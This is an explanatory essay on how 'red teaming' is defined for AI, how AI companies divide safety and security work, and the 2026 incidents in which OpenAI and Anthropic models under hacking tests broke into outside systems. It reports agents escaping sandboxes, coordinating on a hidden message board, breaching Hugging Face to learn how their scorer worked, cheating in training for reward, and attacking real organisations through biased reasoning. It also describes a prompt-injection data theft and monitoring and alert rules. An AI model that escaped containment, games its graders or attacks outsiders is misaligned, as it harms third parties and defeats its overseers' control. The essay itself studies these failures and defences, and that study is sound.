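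One advantage of the order's broad definition was that it explicitly named discrimination, so nobody could argue that biased answers fell outside red teaming because no attacker was involved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the definition from federal policy. Companies kept using the term, as they had before the order, and rules such as the EU's AI Act still call for adversarial testing.

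### Is prompting a chatbot really red teaming?

Many security specialists think AI developers have adopted the name "red teaming" but little of the demanding method behind it. Khlaaf would call most of their work boundary testing or stress testing, which means trying unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. It does not test whether the system can withstand an attack. The difference matters to a company buying the office assistant, which may take the seller's claim of red teaming to mean that somebody checked whether an intruder could steal files through the product and whether the seller would notice.

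Testers also often lack a defined target. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the head of safety at the AI company Cohere, told CyberScoop that red teaming for language models was "super poorly defined". People can talk to a chatbot about anything, and failure is hard to define, so it is hard to decide what to test.

Majumdar and colleagues object more broadly that testing a finished model misses the chance to question the plan. They think a red team should start work before anyone builds the product and continue until its retirement, and should include lawyers, ethicists and other specialists as well as engineers. For the office assistant, such a team could have asked at the design stage why the model needed permission to email strangers. Their proposal would restore the questioning role that armies gave their red teams, but it would also broaden a term whose breadth already causes confusion.

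Prompting can be a real attack, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple prompts often worked as well as attacks that use mathematics to search for a harmful input, and sometimes better. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A conventional red team would easily recognise this as a break-in, even though the testers wrote the prompts by hand.

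Conventional red teams also deceive people to get access, and several participants at DEF CON thought tricking a chatbot was similar. One told CyberScoop it was more like a con than a hack. The security objection is therefore unconvincing against prompting as a method, though it is convincing when testers have no particular attacker or goal in mind.

In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI, participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had chosen for AI agents. They succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025).

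CSET found that by 2024 most people discussing AI red teaming at DEF CON meant prompt-based testing, while those with a cybersecurity background still thought of breaking into networks. It concluded that neither test can replace the other. Even a thousand people prompting the office assistant might never discover that its video software was out of date, and updating that software would not show whether the assistant insults clients.

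### Ordinary users

Researchers who study social harms have nearly the opposite complaint, that an attacker's point of view can miss harm to people who aren't trying to trick the model. At DEF CON in 2023, Carlos Moreno, who helps run an arts and culture nonprofit in Oklahoma, asked a chatbot about William H. Murray, a leading figure in the state's early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans but left out his role in passing racist laws. A student could ask the same question for homework and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

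The organisers' own report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), supports this complaint. The most successful attacks were hard to tell from normal use. People often give a chatbot their opinions or personal details as background, which can lead the model to tell them what they want to hear. Hackers at the event did much the same on purpose.

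Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a red team should cover both security and safety, and should consider innocent users as well as attackers. By "safety" they mainly mean preventing illegal and harmful content, which is narrower than the meaning used here. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and at first the team mostly looked for traditional security flaws and ways to fool machine learning models. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, a growing share of which involved looking for harmful content.

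For each operation, the team records the system, the person the testers imitate, their methods, the weakness and its impact. Testers may imitate a scammer or a typical user. In one test, the team asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. The team sent each such prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in each role. In another test, testers played people in distress, including some who said they intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user receives it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it.

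They recommend starting from a possible impact and working backwards, much as Khlaaf starts from the harm. This is a good reason to have one team look for mistakes, planted instructions and jailbreaks.

Microsoft's report does not compare its combined team with separate ones, though, so it cannot show which finds more problems. The team's security background is still visible in its record of the distress test, which lists the testers' role-play under "Defense Evasion", a category for attackers' tactics, even though they were playing someone asking for help. Although Microsoft combined its testers, they only identify risks, and the teams that build the products have to deal with them.

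### Choosing and protecting the testers

What testers find depends on who they are. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming know little about other cultures, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. At DEF CON, a German-speaking doctoral student found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German. Cattell recalls that he could not grade some submissions at a trial event because he lacked the cultural background.

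Hackers may also prefer some problems to others. At DEF CON, they held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, but only 191 in the challenge on whether a model treated questions about minority groups inconsistently. Interest may not be the only reason for the difference, because participants had to compare several answers to demonstrate inconsistency.

Singapore's government tried recruiting more widely. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, describes a 2024 exercise in which participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. Such exercises also need judges who understand the languages and cultures involved. Cattell's trial event didn't require that knowledge and still needed about one grader for every five participants.

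Testers may also have to read a lot of disturbing material. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about this and let them choose their own topics. In an optional survey, the people who reviewed the attacks mostly reported positive feelings. The DEF CON organisers had a therapist on call, but nobody asked for a session. These results are encouraging, but people who disliked the task could leave or ignore the survey, and a few minutes with a chatbot at a conference is very different from reading its worst answers every working day. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams let staff step away from such work and offer them mental health support.

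### What does a red-team exercise prove?

Feffer and colleagues worry that companies use red teaming as "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including the Anthropic crowdworker study, the 2023 DEF CON event and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour, and no organisers disclosed the full cost of their exercise. Some expert teams worked for six or seven months, while crowdworkers and conference participants had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task.

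All of this can be called red teaming, so a company can say it red-teamed a model without revealing what it tested or whether it fixed anything. Feffer and colleagues also point out a conflict of interest. Employees may hesitate to recommend that their company cancel a release, and outsiders who recommend it usually can't enforce it.

The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems. Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, where a model that a company quietly dropped after red teaming would probably not appear. A developer can also reasonably release a model after fixing a problem.

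Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. They classed 69 as dealing only with risks people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with risks that are bad in any context, such as leaks of private information. They conclude that researchers spend too much effort on the disputed risks. But they searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", which probably brought in many papers about getting chatbots to produce forbidden text. The count also doesn't show that disputed harms are less serious.

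Feffer and colleagues' complaint about missing information is stronger. They propose that every red team should record which version of the model it tested, which threat it was testing for, what access the testers had and who must fix the problems. A customer could then tell which of the four kinds of test a company had done. Feffer and colleagues want to keep red teaming, because in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

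Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim that red teaming can prove a system safe either. They think developers should repeatedly attack and repair a system until attacking it costs more than an attacker would gain. That goal makes sense when there is an attacker, but it doesn't help the Oklahoma student, who spends nothing to trigger the failure and gains nothing from it.

The label can also affect what a company measures. Leal (2025) warns in *Security methods, safety goals* that companies give "security-only" testing to their security staff, who concentrate on preventing breaches and may overlook bias or manipulation. If a company treats the work as safety alone, it may produce impressive documents for a chatbot that a competent jailbreak can still defeat. Leal tested 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical guardrails. All were vulnerable, with attack success rates from a few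 percent to well over 60%. These results are not evidence that a label made anyone overlook the weaknesses.

Leal proposes using security methods and judging the results by how much harm they prevent. For the office assistant, the testers would imitate an attacker but report how many clients could lose files, not just how many prompts worked. This approach works better for break-ins and harmful output than for a model that goes wrong without an attacker.

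### Usage in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI used "red teaming" in close to its older security sense in a technical report on an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment. The company planned "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents look for weaknesses in its research systems so that staff can repair them. The report lists this under automated security testing. It calls tests of models' hacking abilities "evaluations" and the search for new kinds of misbehaviour "alignment audits". These separate names make it easier to see who has to act, but the report is about a break-in and may not reflect how OpenAI uses "red teaming" elsewhere.

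IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the Singapore government's second red teaming exercise. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks from AI applications, whereas the first exercise looked for cultural stereotypes. A security team would call a data leak a loss of confidentiality, but the government kept "safety" in the exercise's title.

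Researchers also still use "red teaming" to mean testing for harmful output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026) is about how to evaluate harmfulness when red teaming language models. Ganguli and colleagues had left that question to their crowdworkers four years earlier.

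## How do AI companies divide the work among teams?

Large AI developers do at least four kinds of work that could cover a failure like the office assistant's. Some staff do ordinary information security, protecting the company's computers, data and models from intruders. Others look for customers who misuse the models, measure the models' dangerous capabilities, or try to make the models behave as intended. Companies often rearrange these teams, so descriptions of them soon go out of date. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published several versions of its rules, and journalists have followed its reorganisations since 2024.

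### Teams at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI separates attacks on its own systems from attacks that people could carry out with its models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company follows Californian and EU rules on advanced AI, mentions a chief information security officer, a head of Safety Systems and a head of Preparedness, the team that measured dangerous abilities. A job notice placed the head of Preparedness inside Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

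Within three months OpenAI had changed much of this. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, according to The Next Web. Heidecke's job had covered alignment as well as tests of dangerous abilities.

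The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a team still exists once its subjects have separate leaders.

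| Work at OpenAI | Who was in charge | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting computers, data and models | Chief information security officer, judging by the title | May 2026 |
| Stopping misuse by customers | Framework describes the work but names no team | May 2026 |
| Alignment | At least partly Safety Systems, under Jain and then Glaese | July 2026 |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Three subject leaders under Jain | August 2026 |

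Under this arrangement, the head of safety is responsible for tests of whether a model can break into computers, while security staff handle a break-in at OpenAI itself, though people might call either one a "cyber" issue. The framework also leaves out whom the chief information security officer reports to, and OpenAI's August statement did not name the three subject leaders.

OpenAI has two emergency plans as well, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents. The safety plan covers many kinds of incident and sets out how staff decide whether an event qualifies, how severe it is and which teams to notify. If an OpenAI model caused a leak like version (d), the cybersecurity plan might apply too, because restricted data got out. The framework has no rule for an event that fits both plans, so whoever first classifies the leak may also decide which procedure staff follow.

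According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts about models in training and testing have gone to safety, security and research staff at the same time since August 2026. Nobody has to classify these alerts as safety or security issues before the teams respond.

### Theft and harmful use

Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for handling models with dangerous abilities. These frameworks typically contain one set of measures against theft of a model's weights (its parameters) and another against harmful use. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's filters on harmful requests. Securing the servers that hold the weights, however, does not stop a customer from asking the model for help with a weapon.

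The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a security standard for protecting model weights and a deployment standard for preventing misuse. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 separated the two in a similar way. OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers "safety mitigations" and "security risk management" in separate chapters. OpenAI protects the weights with encryption, approval by several people and detailed access logs. It uses automated detection, human review and investigations of suspicious activity to counter harmful use.

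These frameworks roughly separate security measures, which protect the company's property, from measures that protect the world against the company's models, even when a criminal is using them. Defending against jailbreaks therefore falls mostly outside the security chapters, although Lin and colleagues would class a deliberate jailbreak as a security problem. A security specialist who joined one of these companies to work on jailbreaks could end up on a safety team.

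A model can misbehave on its own, without a thief or a customer directing it. Anthropic's 2024 policy covered this risk under AI research ability. Once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a separate part on models that might deceive their developers, and proposed automated monitoring of the models' reasoning.

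OpenAI has changed its approach more than once. Its 2025 rules distinguished "Tracked Categories" of risk, such as hacking and biological weapons, from "Research Categories", for which it did not yet have good enough tests. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that the Research Categories included bypassing safety mechanisms and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, since the earlier version had only one sentence on alignment. But it called the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

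By May 2026, OpenAI had made "loss of control" one of four main risk categories, alongside hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation. It covers a model evading its developer's or user's controls, as well as actions that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how independently they can work and how well they can deceive, but calls most of these tiers exploratory. Version (d) fits this category of behaviour if the assistant got round a filter to send the file, but the harm is much too small, because the framework is about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

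The security chapter covers part of the same problem. Under "Insider threats", OpenAI lists screening employees and contractors, and running models in sandboxes, which are closed environments with restricted access to outside networks. The sandboxes may be meant to stop a dishonest employee from using a model to send data out, or OpenAI may regard the model itself as a possible insider, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. In either case, the framework puts a model's tendency to escape under safety and its containment under security. Safety and security measures both failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

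OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the work by the stage a model has reached rather than by the cause of a failure. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. It tests the alignment of models its employees use and monitors them closely. For public models, it guards against both misuse and misalignment. Staff can usually tell which stage a model had reached when it failed, even if they don't yet know why, so assigning work by stage may be more practical than assigning it by cause. However, the document does not prove that OpenAI has reorganised its teams to match.

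### Who reviews the decisions?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board each deal with safety and security together. The group is made up of senior employees from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's announcement of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise the company to release a model, test it further or protect it better. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and may reject the group's advice, and the board committee oversees them.

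A model's capability level triggers these rules. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), because the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating imposes the same duties whether people call Astra a safety problem or a security problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used both words for the framework, with "safety rules" in the headline and "main security document" in the text.

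OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the departure of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the alignment of future, much more capable AI. Leike had just accused the company of neglecting safety. The committee's first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so it was poorly placed to overrule him.

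In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent and announced its four members, who did not include Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, was another member. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". The announcement also calls cybersecurity "a critical component of AI safety", so a security weakness would presumably have counted as a safety concern.

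The committee's powers became broader when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, set out the terms for the committee:

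- It belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board.
- It reviews both safety and security practices in the development and release of models.
- It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Kolter told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". These range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. OpenAI also announced a separate Frontier Risk Council in December 2025 to connect experienced cyber defenders with its teams, but Bloomberg's summary of the plan describes this council as advisory.

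The 2025 restructuring also attached a legal consequence to the words "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements with the two states, explains that when the corporation's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule applies whether the directors call a problem a safety issue or a security issue, but it might not apply if they call it neither. Suppose the office assistant leaked information because it confused two clients with similar names, as in version (a). If the directors treated the leak as a question of product quality, they could weigh the cost of a fix against profits. The agreements would forbid this if they called the leak a safety issue.

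### Professional control of a problem

The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how occupations win control of a kind of work, and he called that control jurisdiction. His book *The System of Professions* (1988) divides professional work into three parts. Diagnosis puts a case into a category, treatment is what the professional does about it, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious. An occupation that persuades others to accept its categories has a strong claim to carry out the treatment. In one of Abbott's examples, Americans used to take their personal troubles to the clergy. Neurologists and later psychiatrists redefined many of these troubles as nervous or mental disorders and took over much of the work.

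Version (d) of the office assistant's failure could start a similar contest. A security engineer who diagnoses an unauthorised disclosure would look for the open route and close it, while an alignment researcher who diagnoses a training fault would look for the behaviour that training rewarded and retrain the model. Each diagnosis leads to a fix that the person making it knows how to carry out.

Abbott's theory also offers one interpretation of OpenAI's reorganisations, though the people involved may not have seen them this way. In December 2023 OpenAI made Preparedness responsible for researching, testing, monitoring and forecasting severe risks. For other work, the team had to coordinate with Safety Systems, Security and Leike's Superalignment team. In Abbott's terms, Preparedness controlled much of the diagnosis but less of the treatment. That is a weak position, because the people who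 build and train a model can argue that they understand it better than those who only assess it.

OpenAI's leaders made a related argument in 2026. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The business news site CTech reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the changes to Preparedness by saying they would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. If any occupation gained control, it was AI research, since the safety teams now reported to a research executive and OpenAI described the people who took over Preparedness's subjects as research leaders. Even testing of hacking abilities stayed under the head of safety instead of moving to information security.

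This history is also evidence against the idea that a new label changes who owns the work. OpenAI called the work "safety" both before and after July 2026, even though the people in charge of it changed.

One weakness of applying Abbott's theory here is that it mainly describes occupations with their own training, qualifications and public standing. OpenAI's teams share an employer that can easily reorganize them. Records of staff arguing over who was competent to judge a model would support the interpretation, but the news reports mostly describe decisions by executives, which have simpler explanations.

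One possible explanation is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company described the change to Preparedness as streamlining, TNW reported, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. But nobody appears to have lost a job when the team was split, so saving on salaries is a poor explanation. OpenAI may simply have wanted fewer separate teams to manage. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes how the company was also replacing executives elsewhere, including its head of revenue.

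Departures probably explain OpenAI's 2024 reorganisation better than its July 2026 one. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after Sutskever and Leike had left. Leike's complaint that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety was about priorities, not about which occupation should control the work. In 2026, according to TNW, Heidecke left after the safety and research teams merged. The merger was also the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, so it looks more like a settled management preference than a response to one person leaving.

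Another closure came in early 2026, when OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so despite the team's name, its closure is weak evidence that the company was giving up on research into misaligned models.

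The new arrangement could still affect who notices a problem. TNW considers it an advantage to have risk specialists next to the engineers who build the models, because a central team's warnings may be filed and never acted on. But no single team sees all the risks. If a model broke into another company's computers to get more computing power for improving itself, the case would concern both the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader, and Jain would have to settle any disagreement between them. The office assistant's leak in version (d) might not clearly belong to any of the three subject leaders, because it involved no hacking, no dangerous biology or chemistry and no self-improvement.

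## Who handled the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and UK AISI soon disclosed that models in their own tests had also acted against outsiders. All the models were working as agents on tests of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the tests. These cases resemble version (d) of the office assistant's failure, but they were far more serious. At OpenAI and UK AISI, security staff responded first, and alignment researchers examined the models' behaviour later. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, months after the first one happened.

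### How the warnings moved through OpenAI

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents got software packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

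The first signs described in OpenAI's technical report date from May, when agents in training began to leave messages for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the report does not specify which team this was or whom it told. The next warnings went to incident responders.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
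|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working, and responders found that someone had administrator control of it | Opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory went online | Reported the flaw to JFrog |
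| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool raised another alert | Linked it to ExploitGym and began to stop the test |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
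| 21 July | | Announced the incident publicly |

The responders of 27 June had discovered that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The on-call staff's findings had apparently not reached the people who decided what to do next.

The repairs closed the route the agents had used in June, but by 8 July agents had found another flaw in Artifactory and were back on the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, using login details they had found online and flaws in its own systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

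Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the breach, it blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. For Hugging Face, this was a break-in by an unknown attacker, and the company could respond without knowing anything about the attacker's training.

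OpenAI (2026) published its announcement under the heading "Security" and called the event an unprecedented cyber incident. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described the event as a lesson about AI safety. OpenAI also promised there to strengthen the models' alignment, so its response was not limited to security.

### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

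Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack, but the safeguards on other companies' models blocked its investigators. Investigators may have to give a model the attacker's commands and malicious files and ask how they work. A filter that checks only this request cannot easily distinguish an investigator from someone planning an attack.

Axios reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in its investigation. Hugging Face used open-source models that it could run itself, without another company's filters. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* identifies one of the models as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

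OpenAI had switched off its own hacking filters for the test, so the agents attacked without that restriction. AI companies usually count such filters as safety measures, but here they delayed or at least complicated the security work of the people investigating the agents.

OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This deals with the problem by checking who is asking instead of what they ask. However, a company that applies only after an attack has begun may lose time when it most needs to act quickly.

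### Separate inquiries into the break-in and the behaviour

OpenAI brought in outside organizations with different skills. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined why the models behaved as they did.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the second inquiry, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but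 joined in anyway.

The inquiry also changed the explanation for the agents' behavior. OpenAI's announcement had described models searching for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers but believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, a check OpenAI had not built. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

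Preventing similar break-ins depends on why the agents did it. If the agents had broken in only to get the answers, OpenAI might have solved much of the problem by storing them somewhere safer. But that would do little about models that have learned to look for ways to fool whatever grades them. A security investigator could establish which files the agents took without learning why they took them.

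The inquiry had several limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any other important removals.

The outside researchers also say they were concerned that being too harsh might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions. They could not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings because its investigation process and planned remedies were outside the scope of the inquiry.

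### Repairing the software and the models

OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog through ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the two companies reproduced the problems and checked the patches together. At least one flaw received a CVE number. The agents had used that flaw against OpenAI's own systems, in activity that did not contribute to the breach at Hugging Face.

The models' behaviour had no comparable catalogue number or patch. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage. It also restricted access to the model's parameters. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the version customers used had the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off or reduced for the test.

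OpenAI then searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour. In one case, a model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common as training went on.

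The test's difficulty contributed to the problem. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that had run out of permitted approaches was more likely to look for forbidden ones, especially if OpenAI let it work for a long time.

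| | Flaws in Artifactory | Behaviour of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to fix it | JFrog, with OpenAI's help | OpenAI's research and safety staff |
| Public record | A CVE number for at least one flaw | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Remedy | Patches | Changes to training, tests and monitoring |
| How others can protect themselves | Install the patched version | Restrict and monitor their own agents |

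OpenAI plans to reward aligned behaviour in more of its training and to set thresholds at which staff must step in when a model misbehaves during training. It will also test the alignment of models it never intends to release. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal prototype, so testing only customer products would have missed it.

OpenAI also rebuilt its test environment. High-risk code now has to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network protection. These changes help regardless of why an agent tries to escape, but OpenAI can't use them to predict whether the next model will try.

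### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its safety incident plan. The procedure will specify when security staff must take part, and could fill part of the gap between the company's safety and cybersecurity plans.

The new procedure starts when staff observe events such as an attempt to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, or an agent getting round another company's security controls. Staff can therefore act before they know the cause. The procedure will also specify who may pause a test, inform affected companies and approve a restart.

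OpenAI also introduced time limits. Its monitors, which read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to prove the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop a test, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless experiments, which could tempt busy staff to dismiss alerts too quickly, but an interrupted test does much less harm than a breach at another company.

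OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after learning what the agents had done, and a future model may misbehave in ways the monitors do not recognise.

### Did calling it a security issue delay the response?

The security label may have narrowed what OpenAI's staff looked for in early July. Responders found a compromised system, shut it down, revoked the credentials and reported the flaw. These repairs were quick and sensible, but the models still tended to look for ways out, and the tests resumed two days after responders opened the incident. An alignment researcher might have asked why the agents kept doing this before agreeing to a restart.

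But security teams don't normally let intruders back in either, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have given a human hacker who had taken control of Artifactory a new account two days later. The staff may have felt reassured because the activity came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack. If so, the word "evaluation" misled them, and calling the event a safety issue might have made little difference.

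Two other weaknesses could each have delayed the response even if everyone had agreed on what to call the problem. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning focused on agents that helped employees write code and mostly did not cover research tests. News of the message board also did not reach the leaders who needed it.

The early warnings were probably less clear at the time than they look now. Agents in a hacking test are likely to trigger security tools, and OpenAI's report gives no count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. The decision of 27 June would be easy to understand if there had been hundreds, but much harder to defend if this was the only such alert that month.

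OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents. The published evidence does not show whether the label contributed to the delay. Notes from the on-call staff would help, particularly if they showed whether anyone had suggested consulting alignment researchers and why those researchers were not consulted.

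### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

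An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup left these models connected to the internet, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access and were in a simulation. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise.

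In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and instead found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept trying to finish its task even though this could cause harm.

The first explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. For the second, researchers also restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. The three models turned out to have different problems:

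- Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but stronger evidence that the internet was real barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that it could attack the company because the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often.
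- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its targets were real. This may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

The term "operational failure" accurately described the mistake in the test setup, but it hid these differences. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have helped Opus 4.7, but it might have helped Mythos 5 less, since that model often disregarded evidence that should have stopped it.

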